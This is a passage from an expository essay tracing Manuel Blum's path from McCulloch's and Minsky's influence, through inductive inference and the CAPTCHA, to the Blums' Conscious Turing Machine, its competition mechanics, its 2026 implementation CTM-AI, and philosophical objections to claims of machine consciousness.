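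The outlines of two long interviews with Blum also name McCulloch but not Minsky. The Gradient's has five headings that name McCulloch, covering more than twenty minutes by their time stamps. Class Central's *Berkeley in the 80s* lists the topics of a 44-minute interview by Umesh Vazirani, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and one heading names McCulloch. Blum may still have talked about Minsky in either interview, perhaps under "Recursive Functions" in Vazirani's.

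The best evidence for a link between these years and Blum's later work is a remark he made about computability. When Odifreddi asked whether there was a connection, Blum said he thought so. He would like to understand consciousness as logicians understand computability, through many different-looking definitions that each capture some aspect of it and all turn out to be equivalent. For example, Turing's tape machine and Minsky's two-counter machine look nothing alike but can compute the same functions. Blum said such an equivalence would show that consciousness is fundamental, though he allowed that it might not be. He credited logicians in general with the approach and did not say that Minsky had suggested applying it to consciousness.

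### Minsky's own view of consciousness

Minsky's later views give some reason to doubt that the plan would work. He told Discover that consciousness is a word that "confuses possibly 16 different processes", and he criticized neurologists for thinking that everything is either conscious or not. If he was right, definitions that each capture some aspect of consciousness may describe different processes, so we shouldn't expect them to be equivalent. Blum could reply that the word fits one of those processes better than the others, but he would need to justify that choice.

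Minsky and Blum also preferred different kinds of theory. Minsky thought mathematics can predict what a simple theory will do, but anything as complicated as the mind has to be simulated. His book *The Emotion Machine* was a plan for a machine that could switch between many ways of thinking, and he guessed that five good programmers could help him build it in three to five years. Blum told Odifreddi that he wanted a minimal model with some level of consciousness, because small and simple things are easier to understand. He didn't expect it to cover the full variety of conscious experience.

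Blum's thinking also has something in common with Minsky's. In *The Society of Mind*, from the mid-1980s, Minsky tried to show how to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself", as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lives* quotes him. Blum's example of a name that comes back half an hour later also depends on mental work that the person doesn't notice. But Blum had read about unconscious mental work in Freud before he studied under Minsky. Minsky himself told Web of Stories that Freud had "the first society of mind", because Freud thought of the mind as many structures that weren't all compatible with one another.

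All these remarks date from at least twenty years after Blum's thesis. They can't show what Minsky told a student in 1962.

### Learning from examples

Blum taught mathematics at MIT, then moved to Berkeley in 1968 and to Carnegie Mellon in 2001. For much of that time he worked on complexity and cryptography. In one paper, he explains how a divorced couple can flip a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car, without either being able to cheat.

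Blum also worked on a problem closer to the mind, inductive inference, which means finding a general rule from examples. He and Lenore Blum wrote "Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference", which his publication list dates to 1975. In the mathematical version of the problem, a learner sees the values of an unknown function one after another, such as 0, 1, 4, 9, and after each value guesses a program for the whole function. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on one correct program, even if it can't detect that this has happened.

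One method is to go through all programs in order and keep the first that agrees with the data. But a program may never halt, so the learner could be stuck running it forever. If some program is known to compute the function within a given time limit, the learner can avoid this problem by rejecting every program that gives a wrong value or exceeds the limit. Blum's second axiom makes this check possible for any complexity measure.

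Without such a limit, no learner can succeed on every computable function. Some pairs of classes even have a learner for each class but no single learner that succeeds on both. In one example, the first class contains every function that is 0 from some point on, and its learner guesses that the values seen so far will be followed by zeros. In the second class, the first value of each function is the number of a program that computes it, so the learner reads off that number.

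For any learner that is supposed to handle both classes, one can construct a function it fails to learn. The function's first value describes the function itself, which the recursion theorem allows. The values after that are zeros until the learner's guess predicts another zero, which must eventually happen if the learner can handle the first class. The next value is then 1, and the process repeats. The function belongs to the second class, but the learner keeps making wrong guesses and never settles on a correct program.

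This result is about thinking in a broad sense, because it rules out a perfect all-purpose learner. But it concerns what a learner can work out, and would apply equally to a learner with no awareness.

### CAPTCHA

Blum's other project related to the mind was the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". He developed it at Carnegie Mellon with Luis von Ahn, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford. In Turing's original test, a human judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer, which might ask a website visitor to identify distorted letters.

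The program has to make up a test that it can grade but that other programs can't pass. This is easy with letters, since it picks the letters first and then distorts them. The test's security depends on an AI problem being hard, much as a code's security depends on a computation being hard. If someone writes a program that reads the letters, the test stops working but AI has gained a new ability. Programs have since learned to read such letters well.

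A CAPTCHA tests what a visitor can do, and passing it is no evidence of consciousness, as Blum's own example of blindsight suggests.

Blum doesn't connect either project with his childhood question in his accounts of his interest in consciousness. In the conversation with Odifreddi, he goes directly from the thesis to his current work. MIT Technology Review mentions the CAPTCHA only to introduce him to readers who may not know theoretical computer science. Han reports that Blum returned to consciousness "occasionally" as he moved into mathematics and computer science at graduate school, so he had not dropped the subject when he chose a thesis on something else. In Class Central's list of topics for the Vazirani interview, "Why consciousness" comes near the end, just after "Whats next".

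## From Baars's theory to the Conscious Turing Machine

McCulloch and Pitts had forbidden Blum to study consciousness when he was a student, and he says the subject remained taboo until the 1980s. Blum and Blum name three developments that helped end the taboo. In 1988 the cognitive neuroscientist Bernard Baars published his global workspace theory. Functional MRI arrived in 1990, and that year Francis Crick and Christof Koch wrote about the "neural correlates" of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies a particular experience. To look for these, a researcher can show people a picture so faint that they notice it only some of the time, then compare brain scans from when they noticed it and when they didn't.

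Blum told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that consciousness became a science because of the brain scanner, but it was Baars's idea that excited him. He had tried for many years to see how anything could explain the agony of pain, and "could not come up with anything". Brain imaging has only a small role in his own theory. He and Lenore Blum argue that even complete knowledge of the brain's circuits, including neural correlates, would not explain how a brain produces pain.

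### Baars's theatre

Baars compared the mind to a theatre. The stage is a small short-term memory, and a person is conscious only of what the actors on it are doing. The audience is a huge number of unconscious processors, each with its own speciality, such as recognizing faces or controlling movement. Whatever happens on stage goes out to the whole audience, and any member may respond. A question can therefore reach the right specialist even if nothing in the brain keeps track of which one that is.

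In Heidelberg, Blum used the theatre to explain pain. The neurologist Oliver Sacks once ran from a bull in a mountain field and noticed the pain of several torn ligaments only after he had escaped. In Blum's interpretation, fear had occupied the stage and kept the pain off it. He argued that pain is agonizing because it can force its way onto the stage and stop a person from thinking about anything else.

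### The talks of 2009 to 2018

Blum spoke about Baars's theory before the 2009 meeting of FOCS, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Lipton reported in *Is There a Test for Consciousness?* (2009) that Blum believed the theory could begin to explain consciousness for the first time. Lipton proposed a "Blum test", a series of interactions that would show whether something is conscious. Several readers answered that nobody can test for something without defining it, though one pointed out that a test that always worked could serve as the definition. Another noted that a conscious person who knew the test could fail it on purpose.

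The Blums later decided that behaviour alone can't settle the matter for machines. Their example is the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognizes its own reflection. They write that it is easy to build a machine that passes without self-awareness, and that the tester therefore needs to know how the machine works.

By 2017 Blum had a sketch of such a machine, but he told his Heidelberg audience that he had "not managed to make it precise". The machine's short-term memory held seven plus or minus two "chunks", a figure he took from the psychologist George Miller. People can remember a seven-digit telephone number long enough to write it down, but have trouble with ten random digits. Miller never defined a chunk, and Blum proposed that it is a pointer, the address of a neuron or processor in long-term memory. Seven pointers into a brain of 10¹¹ neurons allow 10⁷⁷ combinations,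 which is close to the 10⁸⁰ states he gave for the conscious part of his machine. A computer needs only about 33 bytes to record which of those states the machine is in.

Blum said that the processors "negotiate among themselves" and that some can "insist", but the sketch had no rule for working out which would get onto the stage.

Blum was also considering Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far a system's parts work as a whole. He told Odifreddi that Baars's and Tononi's were the only two neurophysiological theories he thought could become computational models. In Heidelberg he said that he didn't yet understand the mathematics of Tononi's theory well enough to combine the two.

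The Blums sounded more confident in 2018. "Basically, we cast the theories of cognitive scientist Bernard Baars in algorithms," they said at the time of Manuel's May lecture in Vienna, according to TU Wien Informatics' *On the Way to Artificial Consciousness* (2018). According to the abstract of Horvitz and Blum's *Fireside Chat with Manuel Blum*, a Microsoft Research event, which describes a new computer architecture, Baars's model gives insight into designing machines that truly experience joy and pain.

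### The definition of 2020

The Conscious Turing Machine (CTM), which the Blums defined in 2020, has seven components:

- **Short-term memory** holds exactly one chunk at a time.
- **Long-term memory** consists of a very large number of processors, all unconscious. For a machine on the scale of a human brain, the Blums suggest at least ten million.
- **The Up-Tree** runs the competition for short-term memory.
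- **The Down-Tree** broadcasts the winning chunk to every processor.
- **Links** between processors form with experience and let them communicate directly.
- **Input** carries information from sensors to the processors.
- **Output** carries commands from the processors to, for example, a leg.

A chunk is now a package of six items: the address of the processor that made it, the time, a "gist", a weight, an intensity and a mood. The gist is a compressed thought, no longer than about two lines of English. It is written in "Brainish", an inner language that can also express images and sensations. The size of the weight shows how much importance the processor gives the gist, and its sign shows whether the gist is good or bad news. The intensity initially equals the size of the weight, and the mood initially equals the weight itself.

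At every clock tick, each processor enters a chunk in the competition. The Blums define the machine's conscious content as the chunk in short-term memory, and its conscious awareness as the reception of that chunk by all the processors. They reduced Miller's seven chunks to one for simplicity, since a few chunks taking turns can simulate a larger memory. They also removed the central executive, a kind of stage manager in Baars's model, because it would need advance information about which processors could help.

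The machine would have blindsight if a break in the Up-Tree stopped visual chunks from reaching short-term memory. It would not be conscious of seeing anything, but links could still carry visual information to the processor that controls walking, so the machine could avoid obstacles.

### The forgotten name

In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum (2024) apply the model to Blum's party example. One processor enters the chunk "What's her name?" with a large weight. The chunk wins, the Down-Tree broadcasts it, and many processors start to search. One finds that the two people met in a neuroscience class. This chunk also wins and is broadcast, which prompts another processor to recall that the woman is interested in consciousness. A third suggests that her name begins with S, and later a fourth suggests T. That prompts a fifth to enter "Tina" with a very large weight, and the name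 reaches short-term memory. The person is conscious of each broadcast but not of the searches between them.

The processors then learn from the result. In the simplest version of the rule, if a wrong chunk reached short-term memory, each processor that was right multiplies the weights it gives by 3/2, and each one that was wrong halves its weights. The processor that suggested S will therefore have less influence next time. If one processor's answers often prove useful to another, a link forms between them, and later answers can bypass consciousness.

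This clearly explains how a name could return without a deliberate search. But it doesn't explain why the name takes half an hour to return, because the model doesn't specify how the processors work. The Blums say they never need to change the basic model to account for a new property of consciousness, since they can always add a suitable processor. That makes the theory hard to refute, a fault McCulloch had found in psychoanalysis.

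### How the competition picks a winner

The Up-Tree works like a knockout tournament, except that chance decides each match. When two chunks with intensities *a* and *b* meet, the first wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The winner takes the combined intensity, *a* + *b*, into the next round.

Suppose three chunks compete: "What's her name?" with weight 6, "I'd like a drink" with weight 3, and "This music is too loud" with weight −1. Their intensities are 6, 3 and 1. If the question meets the drink first, it wins with probability 6/9. The winner then has intensity 9 and meets the music, so the question's overall chance is

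6/9 × 9/10 = 6/10.

The drink's chance is 3/9 × 9/10 = 3/10, and the music's is 1/10. If the drink meets the music first, the winner has intensity 4, and the question still has a chance of 6/(6 + 4) = 6/10. The combined intensities cancel in this way in a tree of any size, so each chunk's chance equals its own intensity divided by the total. If winners kept only their original intensities, the question's chance would be 4/7 in the first arrangement and 5/7 in the second.

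The Blums first tried a version without chance, in which the chunk with the higher intensity always wins the match. In that version, the outcome can depend on how the processors are arranged. With four chunks of weights 3, 3, 1 and 4, in that order, the first chunk wins, but swapping the middle two makes the last chunk win. The probabilistic version also lets minor chunks win occasionally, which the Blums think fits people's faint awareness of their surroundings.

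A competition among 2²⁴ processors, about 17 million, has 24 rounds. At a tenth of a second per round, it lasts 2.4 seconds, which is slow for a brain. Letting eight chunks compete at once reduces this to 0.8 seconds. A new competition starts at every tick, so winners still arrive ten times a second.

### The sources the Blums credit

The Conscious Turing Machine takes global workspace theory from Baars and the aim of defining a very simple machine from Turing. The Blums trace their interest in architecture to models of cognition developed largely at Carnegie Mellon. They name Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Raj Reddy's "blackboard" model, Allen Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition* and John Anderson's ACT-R. Baars credited Newell, Simon and Anderson, so they influenced Blum through Baars's theory as well as through Carnegie Mellon, Blum's own university.

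Complexity theory influenced the details of the model. Chunks have to be small so that each match can finish within one tick. Despite the model's name, its processors have random access, which lets them search a sorted list of a million items in about 20 steps. A Turing machine would have to move along its tape to find a stored item. The competition can also use pseudo-random numbers, another of Blum's subjects, in place of truly random ones. A short random seed produces a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses.

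The Blums cite Minsky and McCulloch only in passing. The first CTM paper lists one work by Minsky, his 1967 book on computation, as a source for a universal Turing machine with 23 states. It doesn't list *The Society of Mind*. The Blums cite McCulloch's attack on Freud in a biographical note, and his 1943 paper with Pitts in a footnote about prediction. The footnote mentions that paper's "nets with circles", or nets with loops, as an earlier idea related to the CTM's constant cycle of prediction, feedback and correction. The formal neuron is not part of the CTM's definition.

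*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) gives McCulloch somewhat more credit. A footnote repeats Blum's 1977 point about inhibition and adds that Turing's model led McCulloch and Pitts to the formal neuron, and that their work gave rise to deep learning. But the Blums present this as an example of how computer science and neuroscience have helped each other, and don't name it as a source of the CTM. Another footnote credits Newell with the idea of a global workspace. The chapters of *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* that define the model and compare it with other theories mention neither McCulloch nor Minsky.

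### Architecture and connections

Blum argued in Heidelberg that a system's architecture makes it conscious, whether the system is made of "flesh and blood or metal and silicon". He pointed out that the Titan supercomputer had 1.7 × 10¹⁵ transistors, about as many as a brain has synapses. He thought it was big enough to be conscious but had the wrong architecture.

This resembles his 1977 remark that connections matter more than the peculiarities of individual components. McCulloch's laboratory may well have prepared him for the thesis, though Blum doesn't mention McCulloch in the lecture and could have found the same idea in Baars or in Carnegie Mellon's models.

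McCulloch and Pitts treated nets as equivalent if they gave the same results, whatever their neurons were like. The Blums, however, hold that the same results are not enough for consciousness, and that a program that imitates the CTM's behaviour with a different internal structure would not in general have the CTM's experiences. The 1943 theorems concern only what nets compute, so they do not bear on the Blums' claim.

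### What a definition can prove

When the listener in Heidelberg objected to his definition, Blum replied that, in his model, whatever is in short-term memory "is defined to be conscious". He compared this definition to that of zero-knowledge proofs, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, someone can prove that a map can be coloured with three colours without showing the colouring. Blum said that such proofs do give away a lot of information, but everybody now uses the term as computer scientists defined it.

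The comparison helps only up to a point. A cryptographer knows that if a proof meets the definition of zero knowledge, the other person learns nothing from it that they couldn't have worked out alone, except that the statement is true. Nobody has a similar way to check that a machine that meets Blum's definition of consciousness feels anything.

In their first paper, the Blums wrote that they believe the CTM would feel conscious, but can't prove it without a definition of the "feeling of consciousness", which they did "not have (yet)". In 2022 Blum and Blum repeated that their definitions don't prove the machine conscious in the usual sense. They argue instead that the model captures common intuitions and explains phenomena such as blindsight and dreams. That is evidence that it describes how information flows in a conscious mind, but information could flow the same way in an unfeeling machine.

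### "AI consciousness is inevitable"

In the latest version of *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, the Blums try to close this gap. They now call the reception of a broadcast "conscious attention". "Conscious awareness" also requires every processor to "unpack" the chunk, which means looking up what its Brainish words refer to. Each word is a pointer to an earlier broadcast, so the Blums have brought back the pointers of 2017 for a new purpose.

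The first words form soon after the machine is "born". A gauge detects a lack of oxygen and enters chunks with increasingly negative weights. When one wins, every processor must try to improve the situation. None has learned how yet, so the machine flails its limbs and cries out. The cry brings in air, and the machine learns to cry when something is wrong. The gauge's chunk becomes the machine's first word for pain, and later words, such as one for the pain of a skinned knee, build on it. The machine also builds a model of the world, in which it labels the parts it can move at will as "self".

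None of this shows that the first pain hurts. The Blums supply that step with an axiom that the machine's unpacking of a broadcast chunk evokes a unique subjective experience. They then prove that conscious awareness evokes a single subjective experience. The proof is very short because they have already assumed that the experience occurs, and it gives someone who doubts the axioms no reason to accept the conclusion.

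PRISM's *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, the notes to a podcast interview with Lenore Blum, argues that if consciousness is computational, "and they're betting it is", then people can specify the computations and build them. That would make machine consciousness possible. Calling it "inevitable" also assumes that somebody will build the right machine.

The Blums count the CTM's broad agreement with many theories of consciousness as support for it. But some of the researchers they cite, including Anil Seth and Nicholas Humphrey, think consciousness requires a living organism. A machine can therefore share features with Seth's theory but lack the one he thinks matters most. The Blums "disagree strongly" that a living organism is necessary, according to Closer to Truth's *Blums’ Conscious Turing Machine*, a summary that Lenore Blum verified in July 2025.

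The model does make a prediction about people. In pain asymbolia, a person knows where a pain is and how strong it is but doesn't suffer from it. The CTM could have this condition in two ways, by labelling an injured knee "self" but not "pain", or "pain" but not "self". Other researchers had proposed each explanation separately, and the Blums predict that both kinds of patient exist. Finding both kinds would support the labelling scheme, though not the claim that a machine with the same labels can suffer.

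### A working version and a broader objection

In May 2026 a group that includes both Blums described a working system based on the CTM. *CTM-AI* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first practical version, although Jean-Louis Villecroze had been simulating the model since at least 2019. The system's processors are AI models. To decide whether a speaker in a video is being sarcastic, one examines the words, another the sound and another the picture. Each writes a gist in English, asks the others questions and scores its own contribution. If the winning score is high enough, that gist becomes the answer. Otherwise the system broadcasts the gist to the processors, forms links between them and tries again.

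With fewer than ten processors usually active, the group replaced the tree with a single draw. The draw uses a formula called softmax, which makes a chunk's chance of being picked grow exponentially with its score. At a "temperature" setting of 1, scores of 6, 3 and 1 would give chances of about 95, 5 and 1 per cent, instead of 60, 30 and 10.

On the sarcasm test the system was right 72.3 per cent of the time, against 71.9 per cent for the underlying model alone. It helped much more with tasks on websites, where success rose from 12.1 to 25.1 per cent. With a different underlying model, accuracy at recognizing humour fell from 70.2 to 66.6 per cent. Removing the broadcast lowered the sarcasm score by 3.5 points, and removing the competition lowered it by 5.6.

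These results show that the architecture can be useful, but not whether it feels anything. Yu and colleagues say they want to move "beyond philosophical debates on machine consciousness". Yet under the 2020 definition, their system is consciously aware whenever all its processors receive a broadcast. Few people would conclude that it has experiences, and the Blums' newer definition requires more.

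*Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) makes the broader objection that science will never settle whether a machine is conscious, however good AI or the measures of it become, because the question is about first-person experience. The Blums can answer that they judge a machine by its architecture rather than by what it says about itself. But they would still need to know which architectures produce experience, and each person can directly observe experience only in their own mind.
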